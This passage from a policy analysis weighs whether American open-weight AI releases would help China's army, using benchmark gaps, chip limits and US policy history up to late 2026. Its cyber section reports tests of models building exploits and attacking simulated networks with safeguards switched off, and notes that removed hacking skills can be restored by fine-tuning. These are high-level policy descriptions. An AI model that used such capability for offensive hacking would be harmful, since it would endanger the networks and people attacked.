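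The hacking training achieved very little. The model wasted time on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches, and training on more puzzles did not fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought so many attempts might deter someone attacking a live system, but not a well-resourced group searching its own copy of a program for flaws. The PLA could certainly carry out that kind of search.

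OpenAI's study covers biology and cybersecurity, which the company's safety policy tracks as routes to severe harm, but leaves out most of what an army does. The policy's threshold for biology concerns help for novices, whereas the PLA has professional scientists. PLA researchers have mostly wanted language models for intelligence reports, planning and electronic warfare. In a military version of the study, researchers would fine-tune the American model and the best Chinese one on the same military records, then have officers compare them on the same tasks. No developer seems to have published such a study.

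Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at the risk each release adds. If ten models in turn are each 2 points better than the best open model before them, together they add 20 points. This is a good reason for American developers to track the total if their own models are the ones setting the record, which was not the case in late 2026.

### Where open models stand

On 3 December 2026 the best open model came from China and was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that keeps a common scale over time, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score:

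| Model | Weights | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

The best American open model is therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one. American open models used to be closer to the closed frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind it when Meta published the model in 2024, while Ergo was 175 days behind on the day its weights came out.

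Other estimates of the overall gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers may have trained their open models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Military tasks are probably more like the private tests, since armies don't publish their intelligence reports. The gap that matters to the PLA could therefore be well over three months.

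Kimi K3.1 Pro is nonetheless a very strong model. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot made it by training its earlier Kimi K3 much further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Anyone arguing that an American release would help the PLA now has to show that the released model would beat Kimi K3.1 Pro at something.

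### Three hypothetical releases

If an American company published a model about as good as Ergo, PLA engineers would gain nothing for most purposes, because they could already have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. There might be exceptions, because an index averages many tests and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one job. Size is probably the more important exception. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a room full of expensive chips, so a small American model should be compared with the best Chinese model that fits on the same machine.

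Now suppose the American model equals Kimi K3.1 Pro. The uplift would be small, but not necessarily zero, because two models with the same average can have different strengths. As an invented example, the American model might save an analyst 22 minutes on half of all tasks and 18 on the rest, while the Chinese model does the reverse. Each saves 20 minutes on average, but a unit with both can save 22 on every task by choosing the better model for it. The PLA might not bother to maintain two systems to save another 2 minutes per task, especially when Beijing wants it to rely on Chinese technology.

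A release at the closed frontier, on the level of Claude Fable 5.2, would be different because it would immediately give the PLA capabilities it would otherwise have to wait for Chinese developers to match. Raschka gives the lag at launch for three Chinese models: 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures suggest a wait of roughly two to four months, though it would be longer judged by the private tests. Many PLA purchases have short deadlines, so the PLA might have a prototype by the time a Chinese equivalent appeared, but probably not a system in wide use.

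The benefit could outlast that wait, because Chinese companies would download the model too. The leading Chinese developers did not build on Llama's weights, but they would find it much harder to ignore a model that was months ahead of theirs. If they built on it and then kept improving at their usual pace, every later Chinese model would arrive a few months sooner, and the PLA would gain indirect uplift each time. This is close to an upper limit, because some of their usual pace comes from catching up, which is easier than leading, and they would have less catching up left to do.

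All of these estimates take the best published Chinese model as the PLA's alternative. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, which a military customer might be able to use. If so, even a frontier release would add less than the public scores suggest.

### What scarce chips do to the benefit

China has fewer advanced chips than it wants, largely because of American export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese developers are finding ways around them. The shortage makes a frontier model that is free to download more valuable to China, because an American developer has already trained it on chips that Washington won't let China buy.

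The PLA would still need chips to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 6,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 75 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 would hold 1,280 gigabytes, too little even if the model were compressed to a quarter of its normal size. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the cost of the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity in the millions of dollars.

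A great power can afford that, so the PLA could still use a frontier model despite the shortage, but the shortage would limit how many people could use it and how much work each could give it. An agent that works for hours on one problem uses far more computation than a chatbot that answers a question. The PLA could prioritize a few valuable tasks, but it would find it much harder to provide a general assistant for every staff officer. Chinese companies also need the same chips to serve their customers and train their next models.

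Efficiency can therefore matter as much as ability. In another invented example, a military computing centre has enough chips to process 500 reports a day with a Chinese model, but analysts want help with 1,000. An American model of the same quality that needs half the computation could handle all of them. If either model saves analysts 20 minutes per report, switching to the American one would raise the daily saving from 167 hours to 333, even though the two would get identical exam scores. If the centre had enough chips to run the Chinese model on every report, switching would save no extra time.

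### Cyber operations

Hacking is the most plausible area for serious uplift. A model that finds and exploits software flaws works directly on computers, so a cyber unit can benefit without fitting new equipment to aircraft or retraining thousands of officers. The unit would also need far fewer chips than an assistant for the whole PLA would. Even if the American model is only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, the unit can keep access to networks it breaks into during that time. It would much rather have the weights than an account that the developer can close.

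The gap between open and closed models has been wide here. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
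| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, as anyone with the weights could do, which makes the comparison more useful for judging an open release. If an American company had released the weights of one of those models that month, the PLA would have gained a tool that could do things no Chinese open model had managed on these tests. But the PLA could also use its own hackers. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack, so the model would mainly help the PLA attack more targets at once. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

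The gap may have narrowed a lot since July. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at costs of around $1,000. Each such improvement reduces what an American release could add.

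According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice environments but kept general coding skills, because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A version without these cuts scored 90.5%, about 57 points more than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 points of that gain. Most of the hacking ability seems to have come with the general ability to write code and work through long tasks. An American company that wanted to publish a strong coding model that was of little use for hacking would probably run into the same problem.

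The cuts do even less to restrain the PLA. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than Moonshot's published version of Kimi. A PLA cyber unit could also fine-tune K3.1 Pro on its own hacking material. Moonshot, a Beijing company, presumably still has the 90.5% version, which the Chinese government could ask for. There is no public evidence that it has asked, but if American analysts used the published score as the PLA's baseline, they could easily set it too low.

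Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. This is a good argument for open models in general, but a weaker one for a frontier American model that American companies can already rent. Publishing such a model would add little to those companies' defences while giving the PLA a private copy. The organisations that would gain most are those that can't use the hosted service or won't send it their code.

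### The cost of holding American models back

If the US restricted its open releases, developers in the rest of the world would use Chinese open models, as many already do. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes how cheap models that users can modify appeal to developing countries that want control over their own technology. In July 2026 Xi Jinping used a Shanghai conference to present AI as an "international public good" and launch a new international AI organisation. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

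Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. A company in Jakarta or Nairobi with an ordinary office task has little reason to pay more for the closed model. It could choose an American open model, but the best one, Ergo, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

When foreigners build on Chinese models, China gains goodwill, possible business for its cloud companies, and attention that helps its start-ups attract investment and talent, according to Webster. Some of that money and talent presumably goes into the next Chinese model, which the PLA can use. Holding back American models could therefore strengthen the PLA's alternatives a little, though nobody seems to have measured this.

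A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with China, so fears of dependence on Beijing apply only to future versions, hosted services and technical support, which the country could lose. It would also inherit any political slant the Chinese developers had trained into the model.

Restricting a model weaker than the Chinese ones would deny the PLA almost nothing, and the United States would lose little influence because few people would have chosen that model anyway. Restricting an equal model looks like the worst choice of the three, since it would give up a real competitor to Kimi and deny the PLA very little. A frontier model would win the most users abroad and give the PLA the most, particularly in cyber operations. It is the only one of the three for which the military argument for restriction is strong enough to weigh against the lost influence.

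### China's own debate

Beijing has begun to worry about open weights for similar reasons. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the government wants to spread its models around the world but fears what the better ones can do to computer networks. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, told Shen (2026) that China might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, especially in open form. Some Chinese companies have warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

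Webster disagrees with observers who thought Xi had settled the matter in Shanghai by calling for more "open source and openness", because the same speech also demanded security and control. Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 and did not, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable at the time. A threat to China's own networks might change its mind, but Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet so closely.

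China's draft export rules, published on 16 October, would restrict open models fairly lightly. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licences and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. But the rules would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

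Export controls of this kind could make it much harder for outsiders to judge which models the PLA has, though they would not take any away from it, because the PLA is a domestic customer. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, American open models would face less competition in other countries. They would also appear further ahead of Chinese models, because outsiders could no longer test the best Chinese ones. An American regulator might then conclude that a planned release would give the PLA something new when the PLA already had an equally good model that no foreigner had seen.

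## How did the case affect US policy on open weights?

The US government decided in July 2024, three months before the ChatBIT story, not to restrict open weights. It had already considered that a foreign army might use them. The decision followed from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order said that published weights had substantial benefits for innovation but also posed substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards. It did not mention Llama or the PLA. Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend a policy.

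### What the government had concluded before the story

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. The report already contained most of the argument that people would make against Llama that November. The agency warned that "countries of concern" could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially. The uses it listed included combat simulation, jamming and strategic decision-making, and Chinese researchers later tried or proposed all three with Llama. NTIA also argued that a country needs fewer advanced chips if it can download a trained model, so open weights could undercut American chip controls. It added that once people run a model on their own computers,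 its developer cannot see what they do with it.

NTIA had very little evidence that any of this was happening. Its list of military uses came from a 2021 article on military AI, written before Llama existed. For the point about chips, it cited the *New York Times* article on 01.AI that EleutherAI considered a misreading. It said some foreign actors were already experimenting with military uses, but gave no example. The ChatBIT paper had come out in a Chinese journal the month before, but the agency did not mention it in its discussion of foreign armies.

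To decide which risks mattered, NTIA used a version of the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

1. Open weights make the risk greater than closed models do.
2. The risk is greater than the one from other technology, including AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. Future releases would add to the risk, beyond what already published models make possible.

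ChatBIT would have done badly on this test. Its base model, LLaMA-13B, was only just large enough to count, and the 7-billion-parameter models in NUDT's satellite application were too small. The third condition is a bigger obstacle, because a chatbot built on a model already in circulation is weak evidence about what the next release would add. NTIA concluded that the marginal risk to military research was unknown. It was also unsure how much a country of concern would gain from American models compared with its own research, and most of the later dispute was about that question.

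The agency therefore recommended against restrictions for the time being. A ban would have cut off much of the research that could reveal whether the models were dangerous, and it would have achieved little if other countries published similar ones. Some commenters also thought the First Amendment might protect publishing weights. NTIA wanted the government to monitor specific risks, set a threshold for each, and have a response ready if one was crossed. NTIA (2024) announced these recommendations under a headline about supporting open models, but kept the option of restricting them later.

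NTIA wanted to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Commenters' estimates in 2024 ranged from about six months to a year and a half. By Raschka's measure, the gap had shrunk to about three months in December 2026, so a government that waits for a closed model to reveal a danger now has much less time to act. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. The ChatBIT paper, for example, was public for more than four months before Reuters brought it to wide attention.

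### The week of the story

The Pentagon's response in November 2024 was close to NTIA's position. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Pomfret and Pang that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. Pomfret and Pang also reported that Washington was finalising limits on American investment in Chinese AI that week. The Treasury had issued those rules on 28 October, four days before the story appeared, so ChatBIT is unlikely to have influenced them.

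Some members of Congress reacted more strongly. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, reports that the House select committee on China indicated on X that it had noticed the story. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, posted that China's military use of Llama demonstrated the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to control exports of AI systems. His post is the most direct use of the case to support a specific law, but the bill was not a response to the case, since McCaul's committee had approved it in May 2024, before the ChatBIT paper existed. The bill expired at the end of that Congress in January 2025 without a vote in the full House.

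On 4 November, three days after the story, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. Its partners included Palantir, Microsoft, Accenture, Deloitte, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Scale AI. Because of the timing, some people suspected that Meta was trying to repair its reputation. Meyer thought the announcement was probably not a reaction to the story, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days.

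Scale AI's work supports Meyer's view. Some military users already had access to Defense Llama on the day of the announcement, so the project must have started well before Reuters published. Meta did know the story was coming, because the reporters had asked it for comment. It could have changed the date or wording of its announcement in response, but there is no evidence that it did. Meyer also argues, more plausibly, that Meta wanted to head off the general hostility to open models that the story stirred up.

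Nick Clegg, Meta's policy chief, used the announcement to argue that the world would soon settle on a standard for open AI, much as many phone makers had settled on Android. He suggested that the standard would be Chinese if the United States held back. In its other replies to the story, Meta had mostly called ChatBIT weak and unauthorised, which put the company on the defensive. Clegg's argument put it in a better position because he could present publishing its models as a service to the country.

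The decision also removed a disadvantage for American contractors that respected Meta's ban on military use, since they had needed the company's permission to use Llama for military work while the PLA's partners ignored the ban. (US Army analysts had already trained one version of TRACLM on Llama 2, and it is unclear whether they had asked for permission.) The new policy helped American forces but did not change how easily the PLA could use Llama.

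### An export rule that spared open weights

On 13 January 2025, ten weeks after the story, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly limited sales of advanced chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. BIS exempted all open weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time.

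Even a closed Llama would have escaped the rule, which applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the first LLaMA-13B needed about:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

That is less than a thousandth of the threshold. The largest Llama model Meta had released by then, with 405 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold.

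BIS also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open model, since there is little point in keeping a model from an adversary who can download a better one. The exemption would have covered more closed models each time anyone, American or Chinese, released a stronger open model.

The bureau justified controlling weights with general concerns about weapons, cyber operations and military use, which did not depend on ChatBIT. BIS had presumably drafted much of the rule before November, but it still had ten weeks to narrow the exemption for open weights if the story had alarmed it. Its parent department had also raised the risk of military use in July. The breadth of the final exemption is probably the best evidence that the story did not change the government's view.

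The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by limiting their access to chips. Open weights played no part in the decision. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on taking office in January, which left NTIA's monitoring plan without the policy it came from.

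### Hawley's bill and the shock of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 a week after BIS issued its rule. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, and two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned AI technology exports to China and imports from it, joint research with Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. As drafted, it seemed to have no clear exemption for published models, so it might have made it illegal for Meta to post weights that people in China could download, or for an American to download DeepSeek's.

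Hawley promoted the bill as an answer to DeepSeek, not to ChatBIT. He had objected to Llama before either appeared. In June 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of the first LLaMA, the model on which ChatBIT was almost certainly built. Their main concerns were fraud, spam, malware and harassment, not foreign armies. In April 2025 Hawley chaired the hearing at which Wynn-Williams testified, so the case did become part of his campaign against Meta after the bill, but it was not the reason for the bill. There is no sign that the bill ever received a vote.

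DeepSeek changed the argument about open weights more than ChatBIT had, because it undermined both sides' assumption that American models were ahead. In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. If so, an American company that published its weights was giving away a lead. Once a Chinese company had published a model that competed with the best American ones, it became much harder to argue that keeping Llama closed would hold China back.

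Supporters of openness could now say that foreigners would build on Chinese models if Americans stopped publishing theirs. This argument had sounded like lobbying when Clegg made it in November 2024, but it seemed much more reasonable three months later. Even OpenAI changed its position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the end of January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and it published gpt-oss that August.

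People who feared China's progress mostly turned to measures that did not require American companies to stop publishing weights. Some wanted tighter controls on chips, since DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia hardware. Others wanted to keep Chinese models off American government devices. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's closed models, which led to the idea that the way to protect American technology was to stop people copying closed models.

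### The government backs open models

The Trump administration settled its position in America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. The plan calls for leading American open models "founded on American values" and leaves the decision to publish with the developer. Its reasons are mostly economic: start-ups can adapt an open model without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can use one on data they can't send elsewhere, and academics need access to weights for research. It adds that open models have geostrategic value because they could become a global standard. To support open models, the plan proposes better access to computing power for researchers and small companies.

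PLA use of Llama is not among the concerns in the *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan's entry in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists support for open-source AI alongside evaluation of international models and national security assessments. The evaluation included testing Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws. This was some of the monitoring NTIA had asked for, but NTIA had wanted to know what foreigners might do with American models, and now the government was also worried about Americans using foreign ones.

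The plan, however, treats open models as good for national security without weighing that against the help they might give an adversary's army, which NTIA had at least tried to do. The omission mattered little in 2025, when American open models were at most slightly ahead of Chinese ones. It would matter more if an American company released an open model that was better at hacking than any Chinese model.

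The administration has kept to its position since. In June 2026 Trump signed an AI directive instructing the military and intelligence agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### From downloads to distillation

By 2026 the main complaint in Washington was that Chinese companies were copying closed models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made that complaint official policy on 23 April in a memorandum on the "adversarial distillation" of American models. He committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing good defensive practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign culprits accountable. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State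 Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Kratsios was careful not to attack open models in general. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique, acknowledges that the memorandum accepts legitimate distillation and takes a softer line on the open-source community. But Kratsios also wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that came from exploitation. On this view, developers may publish their own weights but not what they extracted from somebody else's closed model, a distinction that was easy to miss in 2024.

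The military argument reappeared in this debate, but it was no longer about Llama. Just Security describes a "distillation cascade", in which abilities that Chinese companies extract from American models reach the armed forces through Beijing's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military. Cheung had described a similar path for Llama in 2024. The new argument has the same weakness, since nobody has measured how much the PLA gains this way. But it has two political advantages. It presents American companies as victims, whereas the Llama argument presented Meta as careless. A government can also act on it without telling any American company what to publish.

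The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign groups that extract abilities from American models and the networks that supply those groups with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

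The bill protects closed models, so it would not have applied to anyone who downloaded Llama 2 and fine-tuned it for the PLA. The Entity List does not prevent such use either. The Commerce Department added NUDT to the list in 2015, but NUDT's inventors still used Llama 2 nine years later, because American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone may obtain freely.

Outside experts mostly accept the bill's aim but disagree about its reach. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls it a strong starting point but asks for changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, calls on the government to also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Just Security warns that full sanctions would cause trouble for American companies that have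 built products on Chinese open weights. For example, Anysphere's coding tool Cursor runs on a model made from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Like ChatBIT's makers, Anysphere added its own training to a foreign base model. It says that about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model went into Kimi and the rest into its own training.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the debate. Fedasiuk (2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on theft, and that Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, and the other, mostly software engineers who rely on those models, fears the cost. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sided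 with the second and said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Fedasiuk proposes sanctions for large-scale fraud but not for distillation as such, and expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

### Proposals still open in December 2026

Congress had several relevant measures before it in the autumn:

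| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Name and possibly sanction foreign groups that copy closed American models | Through committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal standards body write voluntary guidance against distillation | Announced in October |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
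| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and their derivatives | In the Senate's draft in October |

H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. In June the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) had pushed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with several measures on chips and cloud computing. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

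The AI Cyber Defense Act, sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, is the mildest of the four. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST, the standards body, would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models. Harrigan fears that China is content to stay six to twelve months behind and copy American work for 5–10% of the cost. Most public tests in 2026 found a smaller gap, and the percentage is Harrigan's own estimate.

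Zhou (2026) details the two procurement bans in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Section 1651 names the makers of models including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and extends to derivatives that anyone makes from those models by fine-tuning or distillation. The Pentagon could therefore use Llama itself but not DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3, even though that version contains Meta's weights. Excluding that version is a sensible precaution if DeepSeek's training could have introduced hidden flaws, but the ban will take some effort to enforce because software companies do not always disclose which model they started from.

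Neither ban would apply to ordinary private use. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced defences that it said cut the reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90–99%. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that such measures could reduce the need for the government to step in. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

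None of the four measures would stop an American company from publishing weights. People are still debating whether to license open models, and the investor Bill Gurley attacked the idea in *The Washington Post* in July 2026. A broader AI safety law could also apply to some open releases. But no proposal to restrict American open weights over the PLA's use of Llama seems close to passing.

### How much the case counted

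McCaul and Wynn-Williams used ChatBIT as an example of American technology in Chinese military hands, and Cheung used it to argue that Meta's licence was worthless. They were right about the access and the licence. But McCaul argued for export controls on the grounds that PLA-linked researchers had used Llama, without addressing what those researchers would have used otherwise.

Pineau and Meta's spokesperson used the same case to play down the danger. Their replies were a reasonable defence of the first LLaMA, but a poor basis for policy on later models. Hannas's remark about the cookie jar went further, because it implies that nobody can keep China away from American AI and that restricting open weights is therefore pointless however good the models get. The government has never accepted this argument for closed models, as its efforts to stop distillation show.

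Nothing in the public record ties a US government decision on open weights to ChatBIT. NTIA raised the same worry before the story broke and decided to wait, BIS exempted open weights soon after it, and the AI Action Plan then promoted them. The story was also unlikely to influence policy because it came four days before a presidential election that brought in an administration more favourable to open models. Officials may have discussed the case in private or in classified documents, and it probably made some members of Congress more suspicious of Meta. It may also have delayed or softened support for open models, but nothing the government published shows this.

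The case could also have changed what Meta was willing to release. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the new safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. Meta also had commercial reasons for caution. It has not said that the PLA's use of Llama played a part.

In 2024 McCaul cited the PLA's use of an American model as a reason to keep American AI out of China. Two years later, congressional leaders used evidence about the PLA to support developing American open models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee attached an annex about the ties between Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force to their report on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared those models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers kept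 buying after a 2012 warning from the House intelligence committee, and that later cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. Their first group of recommendations is to build more competitive American open models as an alternative.
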